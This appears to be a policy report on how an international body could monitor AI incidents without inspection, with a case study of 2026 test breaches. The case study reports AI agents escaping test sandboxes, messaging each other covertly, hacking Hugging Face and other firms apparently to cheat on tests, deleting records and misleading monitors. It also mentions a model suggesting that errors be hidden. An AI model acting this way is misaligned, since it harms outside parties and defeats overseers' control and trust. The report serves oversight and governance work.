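# International monitoring of AI incidents without on-site inspection

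## Who holds the information about an AI incident

International monitoring of AI incidents means collecting reports of harm from AI systems across borders, so that one organisation can notice a danger early and warn governments and companies that have not yet encountered it. Aviation, nuclear power and drug safety have used incident reports for decades, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits such monitoring with making high-risk industries safer. As of December 2026, no international organisation does this for AI. A few laws require companies to report to their own governments, and public databases draw mostly on the news. Any future monitoring body would start from a weak position, because the company that built an AI system holds much of the evidence about an incident, and no international official has a right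 to enter its premises and inspect that evidence.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which distinguish harm that has happened from harm that might happen.

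An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use (including misuse) or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be of four kinds: injury to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests ten cases against a set of alert criteria. In one case, a software maintainer rejected a contribution from an AI coding agent, and the agent then researched the maintainer and targeted them in public. Damage to a person's reputation counts as a violation of rights.

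A **serious incident** causes greater harm, such as a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A fatal crash caused by a self-driving car would qualify. Perset and Aranda let each country judge what counts as serious, and the legal definitions differ.

An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a chatbot giving a user workable instructions for a chemical weapon that nobody acts on. The OECD also counts **near misses** as hazards. These are events that came close to causing harm but didn't because of a safeguard or luck. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in to services. Gomez and colleagues rate the actual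 harm at 2 to 3 and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 to 5, on a scale where 5 is catastrophic.

An incident harms someone, and that person may complain, but the only evidence of a hazard may be an entry in a company's records.

### What each party can see

Several companies may be involved in supplying a model to the person it harms. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer that trains a model from the host that runs it on servers and the deployer that builds it into a product. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, while Mistral trains a model that Microsoft hosts and other firms build on.

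The **developer** has the richest evidence: the results of its internal tests and, where it also hosts the model, usage data and logs of what users typed and what the model did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers monitor this material in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and providers periodically review pooled logs for failures that the first two layers missed. Only developers could produce some of the resulting figures. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which Gomez and colleagues put at around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than 1 in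 1,000, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

A developer can see only what happens on its own systems. It may see its model help someone towards a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but have no way to learn what happened next. The people who could observe the resulting harm did not see what led to it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". They add that developers hold nearly all the early warning signs for most types of incident but have the least institutional incentive to report them, and they argue from this for compulsory reporting. The claim about "most" incidents rests on only ten cases and the assessors' own judgement, which is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

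Developers also miss things inside their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents, presumably closer to outages than to injuries, so the figure applies only loosely to public harm. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on private hardware, so usage data is scattered among many small hosts or not kept at all.

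Unreleased models are harder to monitor from outside. Outsiders can learn about a public product without the company's cooperation, through user complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' attention. These sources don't exist for a model that only the company's own staff use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and regulators cannot independently establish which such models exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Developers increasingly rely on these models for their own research, yet *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on them. The test breaches of 2026, discussed in the next section, arose from developers' own testing.

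The deployer knows how an AI system is used. For example, a firm that sells CV-screening software knows which employers use it and what they complain about. But it usually cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or in its own product, and it cannot see whether the same fault occurs at other firms. The hosting provider may also hold relevant data, but its customers expect confidentiality, which limits what it can examine and share.

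The **victim** knows about the harm but often little else. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some diffuse harms can be detected only through reports from affected people, because no single record at the developer or deployer looks abnormal. Yet victims may not know that an AI system was involved. Mengesha and colleagues describe a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

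A **national authority**, the office that receives incident reports under a law, can demand information that victims and journalists cannot, but it still depends heavily on what companies send. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. Two cases from Gomez and colleagues show that the people who need evidence may not be the ones who hold it. In one, Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody has confirmed whether AI was involved. In the other, OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities.

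The **public** sees what reaches the news. Two databases collect these reports: the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the first, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the second. Just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. The OECD's *AI Incidents* says that cases in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the databases also lack the activity logs, system details and information about an AI agent's tools that an investigator would need to find a cause. The OECD's reporting form does not fully fill this gap, and *Towards a common reporting framework for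 AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) says governments may want additional guidelines for obtaining information on causes and mitigations from actors with privileged access.

Outsiders sometimes detect incidents that no developer can. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, funded influence operations that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and media auditors identified the pattern, and Gomez and colleagues judge that someone with full access to every developer's data would still have missed it. A monitoring body that relied only on developers would miss such operations too.

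### Why inspectors cannot fill the gap

In other fields, an international body can send inspectors to a site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors at an AI developer would review code, read documents and training records, check that the company applies its tests and safeguards, and interview key staff. At a data centre, they would compare chips with a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and look for tampering. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, also describes inspectors counting chips in person, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties.

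These proposals mainly aim to catch forbidden training runs. For incidents, chip counts would matter little. Logs, test records and interviews would be more useful because they would let an outsider find events that the developer never reported and compare its reports with the original records. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs and concealed code among the ways to defeat inspection, but without inspection the monitoring body has to work from copies and summaries that somebody else chose to send.

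Trade secrets are one obstacle. A developer's weights, algorithms and training data are worth a great deal to a rival, and an inspector with access to them could probably leak them. There is a precedent from the 1990s, when the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.

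National security makes disclosure riskier because governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a strategic asset. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which even the location or capacity of a computing site could reveal sensitive information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly says that a checking scheme that is reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control until the superpowers settled for satellites and other remote methods in the early 1970s. Such methods help less with AI incidents. A satellite can detect a data centre's heat, but it cannot distinguish a harmful conversation inside from a harmless one.

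Users' privacy would still be a problem even if companies and states agreed to give outsiders access. People type personal details into chatbots and expect them to stay private. Removing names protects users only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

Inspection also faces a legal obstacle, because inspectors need the consent of the state whose territory they enter and no treaty provides it for AI. Researchers have drafted agreements, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which borrows its language on remote monitoring from Cold War arms treaties but binds no state. Technical substitutes that would check a claim without exposing secrets are also immature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and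 colleagues (2025) expect the hardware-based ones to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The UN board maintains that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight, but it expects an incremental approach to begin with techniques such as self-reporting and tamper-resistant audit trails, which is roughly where a monitoring body would start.

### The four links between an incident and the monitoring body

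An international body that cannot inspect sites depends on others to send it evidence. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route by which incidents reach a public database as a funnel of six filters, with biases that multiply from one to the next. For an international body, the route reduces to four steps. Someone must detect the event, recognise it as an AI incident, and report it to an authority, which must then pass the report on.

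Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident's chances of getting through the four links are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, each measured among the incidents that got through the previous link. The body would then learn of only about 6% of incidents (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.063), even though at least 30% of incidents get through each link they reach.

| Link | Chance of getting through | Left out of 1,000 | Arrivals if this chance alone rises by 0.1 |
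|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 0.6 | 600 | 73.5 |
| Recognised | 0.7 | 420 | 72.0 |
| Reported | 0.5 | 210 | 75.6 |
| Passed on | 0.3 | 63 | 84.0 |

The last column shows which link is most worth improving. Raising one link by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the product of the other three, which is largest for the weakest link. Here that is passing on, where the improvement brings in 21 more incidents per 1,000, compared with 9 for recognition. This assumes that a 0.1 improvement takes the same effort at every link, which it may not. Even if authorities forwarded every report they received, only 210 of the 1,000 incidents would arrive.

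The arithmetic also assumes that incidents reach the body by a single route, but the body can learn of them through the press too. If the press independently caught 3% of incidents, the total would rise to about 9%, though in practice both routes are probably more likely to catch the same conspicuous events. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that changing one link leaves the others unchanged, but a company that fears the consequences of reporting incidents has a reason to look less hard for them.

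Each later step in designing a monitoring system mainly affects one link. Legal duties and rewards for disclosure affect reporting. The institution's form and alert threshold affect the passing on of information. Searches for unreported incidents and for patterns in pooled data improve detection. Outside checks help with recognition by establishing whether the reporter identified the event correctly.

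The weakest link depends on the kind of incident. For the credit-scoring model, the chance of detection might be 0.2 and the chance of recognition 0.3. With the other two links unchanged, fewer than 1% of such cases would reach the international body, and better detection would help most. The developer of an unreleased model may well notice an event inside it and understand what happened, with chances of perhaps 0.9 and 0.8, but have little reason to tell anyone. If the developer reports one such event in ten, and authorities pass on three reports in ten, about 2% of these events reach the body. Raising the reporting rate to two in ten would double that share.

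## What outside bodies learned of the 2026 test breaches, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. They had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do, and they believed the test environments were sealed. OpenAI's models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, entered parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its past test runs and found three break-ins by its Claude models.

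These cases are unusually well documented. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later statements by Anthropic and the European Commission.

| What happened | Who knew | Whom they told | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
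| From January: Claude models enter outside organisations' systems during tests | Nobody at Anthropic or its test partner | Nobody | Nothing |
| 26 May: OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI | No outside notice on record | Nothing |
| 27 June: an alert leads OpenAI's responders to a running test | On-call responders | No outside notice on record | Nothing |
| 5–6 July: responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software store | Incident responders | The software's maker | Nothing |
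| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | Law enforcement, by 16 July | On 16 July: an AI agent of unknown origin broke in |
| 20 July: the two companies match their evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The Commission, before publication | On 21 July: the agents were OpenAI's |
| 23–24 July: Anthropic searches old test runs | Anthropic | Test partner and victims on 27 July; the Commission, before publication | On 30 July: three incidents |
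| August: Anthropic finds a fourth incident | Anthropic | The affected parties | After 31 August: the fourth incident |

### How OpenAI discovered its own breach

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet against the rules. After the 27 June alert, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found a much deeper compromise and took the software store offline, but cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how much the communication between agents mattered.

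The company detected a hazard but failed to recognise it, and recognition is the second of the four links between an incident and a monitoring body. A duty to report would probably have changed little on those dates, because the people handling the alerts did not think they had an AI incident. Judging its own system with hindsight, OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

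Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when it was flagged by its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts. By then the agents had run their own code in dozens of places on its production systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test. In a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concludes that the agents had guessed it might hold the test's solutions.

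When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose model was behind the agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Neither company knew that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. On 19 July, a new alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure started another investigation. The following day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had also found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange led OpenAI to realise that the two investigations concerned the same incident.

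Each company held half of the evidence, and nobody combined the two halves until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. A body that received technical details from both victims and developers might have done so sooner, if Hugging Face had already found the server name and was willing to share it.

Few victims could have supplied such evidence. Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to a model it ran on its own machines. A small firm might not have had the logs or the staff to do this.

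The details became public gradually. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion but did not explain that Hugging Face's evidence had helped to connect the two investigations. A week later it added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face had by then published a 23-page report, while OpenAI was still promising a fuller account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the earlier alerts in late August, 60 days after the alert of 27 June.

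The OECD's public monitor has an entry for the case dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that no customer data was stolen. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later report, which describes an agent downloading a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. A database built from news reports can be fast, but it carries over any errors or omissions in the first announcements.

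### What Anthropic found in old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and by the second had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the test machines could reach the internet, although Claude had been told that they could not.

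In the first incident, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. In the second, a model published a harmful software package in a public library. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. The library's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, apparently without anyone tracing it to a test of Claude. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

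Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months, but nobody had a reason to look for it until July. Without that search, the incidents could easily have stayed unknown.

In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

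Recovering the known cases is decent evidence that the method works, but the count would omit any incident that misled the reviewing model. Anthropic reports a similar failure when it tested a new set of monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors missed the software-library incident because they accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. After more tests it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It now says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that its first analysis was limited partly because it was rushed. It also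 later reported that the model in the first incident had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July. A monitoring body would need both reports, and would have to treat the cause given in the first as provisional.

One government body, the UK AI Security Institute, had evidence from its own testing and didn't need to wait for a developer's report. On 4 August it reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during that testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

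### The German wiki and RubyGems

Outside researchers revealed two more OpenAI incidents. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

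Accounts conflict over what the Commission received. ABC Color and The Next Web quote its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed an incident report from OpenAI but would not give its date. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. A named spokesperson's confirmation is stronger evidence, so OpenAI probably did file a report. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so before or after the researchers published.

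On 11 September, independent researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the EU AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. If OpenAI's version is right, there may have been little to report. The registry's logs might help show what happened, but a body that receives only the developer's reports would not see them.

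### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, amid calls from AI executives for a coordinated slowdown, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, it covers problems such as unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems. It applies from development and testing through to public use. An event can qualify even if it harmed nobody and fits no wider pattern. The framework is therefore broader than a rule limited to serious incidents, and it would seem to cover the wiki episode, in which nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

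OpenAI released six previously undisclosed cases with the framework, none with significant consequences. In one, a model answering a question during development put its own document on the internet and then cited it as a source. In another, a model suggested ways to hide its errors or invent data it had failed to find. Both cases dated from May, more than three months before the public heard of them.

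Because the framework is OpenAI's own policy and not a law, the company judges whether an event falls into one of the categories, and it can revise the policy later. Readers of the six reports cannot tell whether they cover most of the qualifying events or a small selection, because only OpenAI has the records needed to count the rest.

### What the Commission learned, and how long it took

On 23 July the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. On 31 July, officials quoted by The Indian Express said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before publicly disclosing the breaches. Whether EU law required these notifications is disputed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable, while Küsters,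 in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the law probably exempts testing before release.

The officials' statement implies limits on how long the delays could have been, assuming that each company told the Commission only after it understood what had happened. The detection date in the table is the day the developer recognised the incident as its own.

| Incident | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to notice to the Commission | Detection to publication |
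|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | About 1 day at most | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first three | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days at most | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | 6 to 8 months | No public date | Found in August, published after 31 August |
| German wiki | No public date | No public date | Weeks |
| RubyGems | No public date | No formal report by 18 September | Outside researchers published 15 to 19 weeks after the event |

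For the incidents disclosed in July, most of the delay came before detection. If Anthropic had told the Commission within minutes of finding its earliest case, the total delay would have fallen by at most 7%. A routine search of old test runs would have shortened it much more than a stricter reporting deadline. In the wiki episode, a deadline would probably have helped more than a search, because OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode and the public did not.

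The July figures may also make self-reporting look more reliable than it is. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI discovered its own role, so silence would have been risky, and the AI Office was about to gain enforcement powers on 2 August. The case does not show whether OpenAI would have disclosed its role as quickly if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. Anthropic did disclose incidents that its victims had missed, which is better evidence of willingness to report, but it did so nine days after OpenAI had set the example.

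The Commission had early notice but not all the information it wanted. On 1 September it confirmed that it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers. In October its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. That report came 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers also dispute how far the AI Act applies here. The Commission may therefore have to argue for its right to the answers.

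Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000, but this is not a reliable rate because the search covered only one developer's cybersecurity tests and missed a set of runs that contained a fourth incident. All four came from tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four independent ones. Break-ins also leave records in both the developer's transcripts and the victim's logs. A biased credit-scoring model may leave no comparable record, so the delays could be quite different.

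## Choosing the form of an international monitoring system

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their test breaches before telling the public, but no international body existed to warn other governments. Most proposals for such a body follow one of four designs: a central registry, a federation of national authorities with a small hub, a scientific observatory that publishes assessments, or a confidential channel between two states.

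To compare these forms, suppose a US developer finds in its old test records that one of its models published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 machines in four countries before the software library removed it. An outside supplier built the test environment. Two other developers, one in Britain and one in France, use the same supplier, so their models may be able to get out of their test environments in the same way. (The package comes from one of Anthropic's incidents; the four countries and the British and French customers are fictional.) A good system would warn those two developers quickly without teaching anyone else how to repeat the attack.

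### Seven choices behind any reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. It describes any reporting system in terms of seven design choices, which also work as a checklist for an international system.

| Choice | Options | What it decides in the example |
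|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Whether the developer risks a fine by reporting |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Whether the owners of the 15 machines can add what they know |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Which specialists handle the case |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Whether the package counts if it damaged nothing |
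| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether the developer may stay silent |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether competitors learn the developer's name |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Whether the supplier's other customers get a warning |

The policy goal constrains most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer its mistakes. US aviation separates the two functions by having the Federal Aviation Administration regulate airlines while NASA, which has no power over them, runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System and can promise reporters anonymity. An international AI body would be closer to NASA, since it could not fine anyone. That should help it attract voluntary reports, but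 it would help less with reports that a regulator passes on, because the company presumably wrote those with the regulator in mind.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people when the evidence is scattered. For pesticides, US agencies draw on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories. In the example, a system open only to developers would miss what the machines' owners know about the damage.

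The type of incident affects how widely a report can circulate. Wei and Heim classify harm an AI system does to outsiders as a safety matter and attacks on the system itself as a security matter. They consider sharing information about safety hazards critical to learning, but warn that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks. If the report of a safety incident contains a working attack, the receiving body would have to circulate the cause (for example, a test machine with internet access) and restrict the technique.

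### One report through four designs

Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that an international alert can work only if it is clear who has access to which data at each point on an incident's path. The table shows this for simplified versions of the four designs.

| Design | Who receives the report | Who analyses it | Who may see it in full | Who issues the warning |
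|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The registry | Its own staff | Registry staff, perhaps member states | The registry |
| Federation with a hub | The authority in the developer's country | That authority; the hub compares summaries | That authority | The hub, once the authority agrees |
| Scientific observatory | The observatory, usually after publication or with names removed | A panel of scientists | The developer and its regulator | Nobody directly; governments read the assessment |
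| Two-state channel | The other state's contact point | A joint working group | The two governments and the group | Each government, to its own companies |

A **central registry** could act fastest. Its staff would hold reports from every developer, so if one of three developers sharing a supplier reported an incident there, they could warn the other two that day. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body of this kind in an open letter on 13 October 2026, CNA reported. It would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. The Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, wants mandatory reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours but does not want a global regulator, according to The Free Press Journal's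 *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*.

If developers report to the registry directly, this also avoids the step that passes on the smallest share of incidents in the first section's invented figures, and the registry receives 210 of 1,000 incidents instead of 63. But developers may be less willing to report to an international body than to their own government. If they report a share *r* of the incidents they recognise, the registry receives 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × *r*, or 420*r*. That is more than 63 unless *r* falls from 50% to 15% or less.

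The biggest danger is a leak, because one theft could give attackers working methods from every developer in the system, and states will withhold reports if they fear this. A low threshold for reporting could also leave analysts with too many trivial cases. Large developers employ many of the relevant experts, so they might supply the registry's staff and influence what it treats as significant.

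In a **federation**, the US developer would report to a US authority, which would send the hub a summary giving the cause and the supplier's name but keep the details of the attack technique in the US. The hub would ask its British and French members whether any of their developers use that supplier.

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, proposed a distributed system of this sort in May 2026, in which governments, multilateral bodies and frontier developers would jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. Its report has six pillars, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, and argues that existing ways of sharing information about cross-border risks and responding to them are inadequate. The Future Society's *International AI governance* calls for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning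 systems and coordinated response. In an October follow-up, the group argued that to stop moderate incidents from becoming crises, governments need the ability to detect and respond to incidents at home and a dedicated channel for sharing warnings with other countries.

The "federated hybrid" model from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a plan for the United States. It is "federated" because a central authority sets minimum requirements that other agencies adapt, and "hybrid" because it combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. CSET found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Minimum requirements would matter even more between countries.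 The investigation agency is harder to copy internationally, because an international body without inspection rights would have to rely on national investigators.

Many countries also have little incident reporting to connect to a hub. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

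Slow clearance is the other weakness. Suppose each authority has an 80% chance of approving a warning within a week. If only the country that sent the report must approve, the hub can issue 80% of its warnings within the week. If five countries must approve independently, it can issue only 33% (0.8⁵). Only the originating authority's approval should therefore be required, though that authority could still delay a warning to protect a domestic company. Agreeing on responses in advance might help. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that organisations exchange their "if-then" plans before a crisis, including how they would act on a signal. For instance, a US authority could commit in advance to releasing the name of any supplier whose fault might affect other developers.

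A **scientific observatory** would probably help the British and French developers too late. In 2023 Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The observatory's tasks would include a standardised incident database. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does part of this work. It released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control in September 2026, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General appealed to outside experts, including those at AI companies, to engage with it.

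An observatory's assessments take time. The World Internet Conference, for example, stopped collecting data for its country assessment on 31 August and published the assessment in November. A delay of two months or more is tolerable for studying why test environments keep failing, but too long for warning the next victim. An observatory also depends on what companies choose to publish or explain, so companies can shape its conclusions by choosing what to disclose.

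The **two-state channel** has a narrower purpose. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is a one-page plan for a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive exchange. Its main concern is that one government could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack by the other. Each government would report within 48 hours, through existing secure contact points, if an AI system caused any of the following:

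- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for over an hour.

The report would cover the model, the nature of the failure, the damage, whether the problem is contained and what happens next. Developers from both countries would review it together, so they would have to show their failures to direct competitors.

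The package in the example would probably not qualify, because it hurt nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and may well have caused less than $200,000 in losses. A $25.6 million scam that Wei and Heim mention, in which criminals used AI, arguably would qualify, although neither government is likely to mistake a fraud for an act of war. Even if the US did report the package to China, the channel would not inform Britain or France. The channel would be more useful if the package had run on Chinese government machines.

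US officials announced plans for an AI incident line before President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026. The two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Worsening relations could also close such a channel when it is most needed.

For now, a federation looks like the most practical core, because it doesn't require governments to send secrets abroad. The hub should also accept reports directly from companies, researchers and victims, so that one slow or missing authority doesn't block reporting. A US–China line could run separately. A full registry would detect more if developers were willing to use it, but there is little evidence on whether they would be. OpenAI and Anthropic did notify the Commission, a foreign regulator for both, but the Commission controls access to a large market, which a new international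 body would not.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments, scientists and companies repeatedly called for shared incident reporting. None of their initiatives has yet created a body to receive the reports.

| Initiative | Backers | What it would do about incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the Commission's president; 30 countries and the EU by 6 November | Share reports of serious safety incidents; explore a new institution |
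| Scientists' letter, 13 October | About 400 scientists | Create an international registry |
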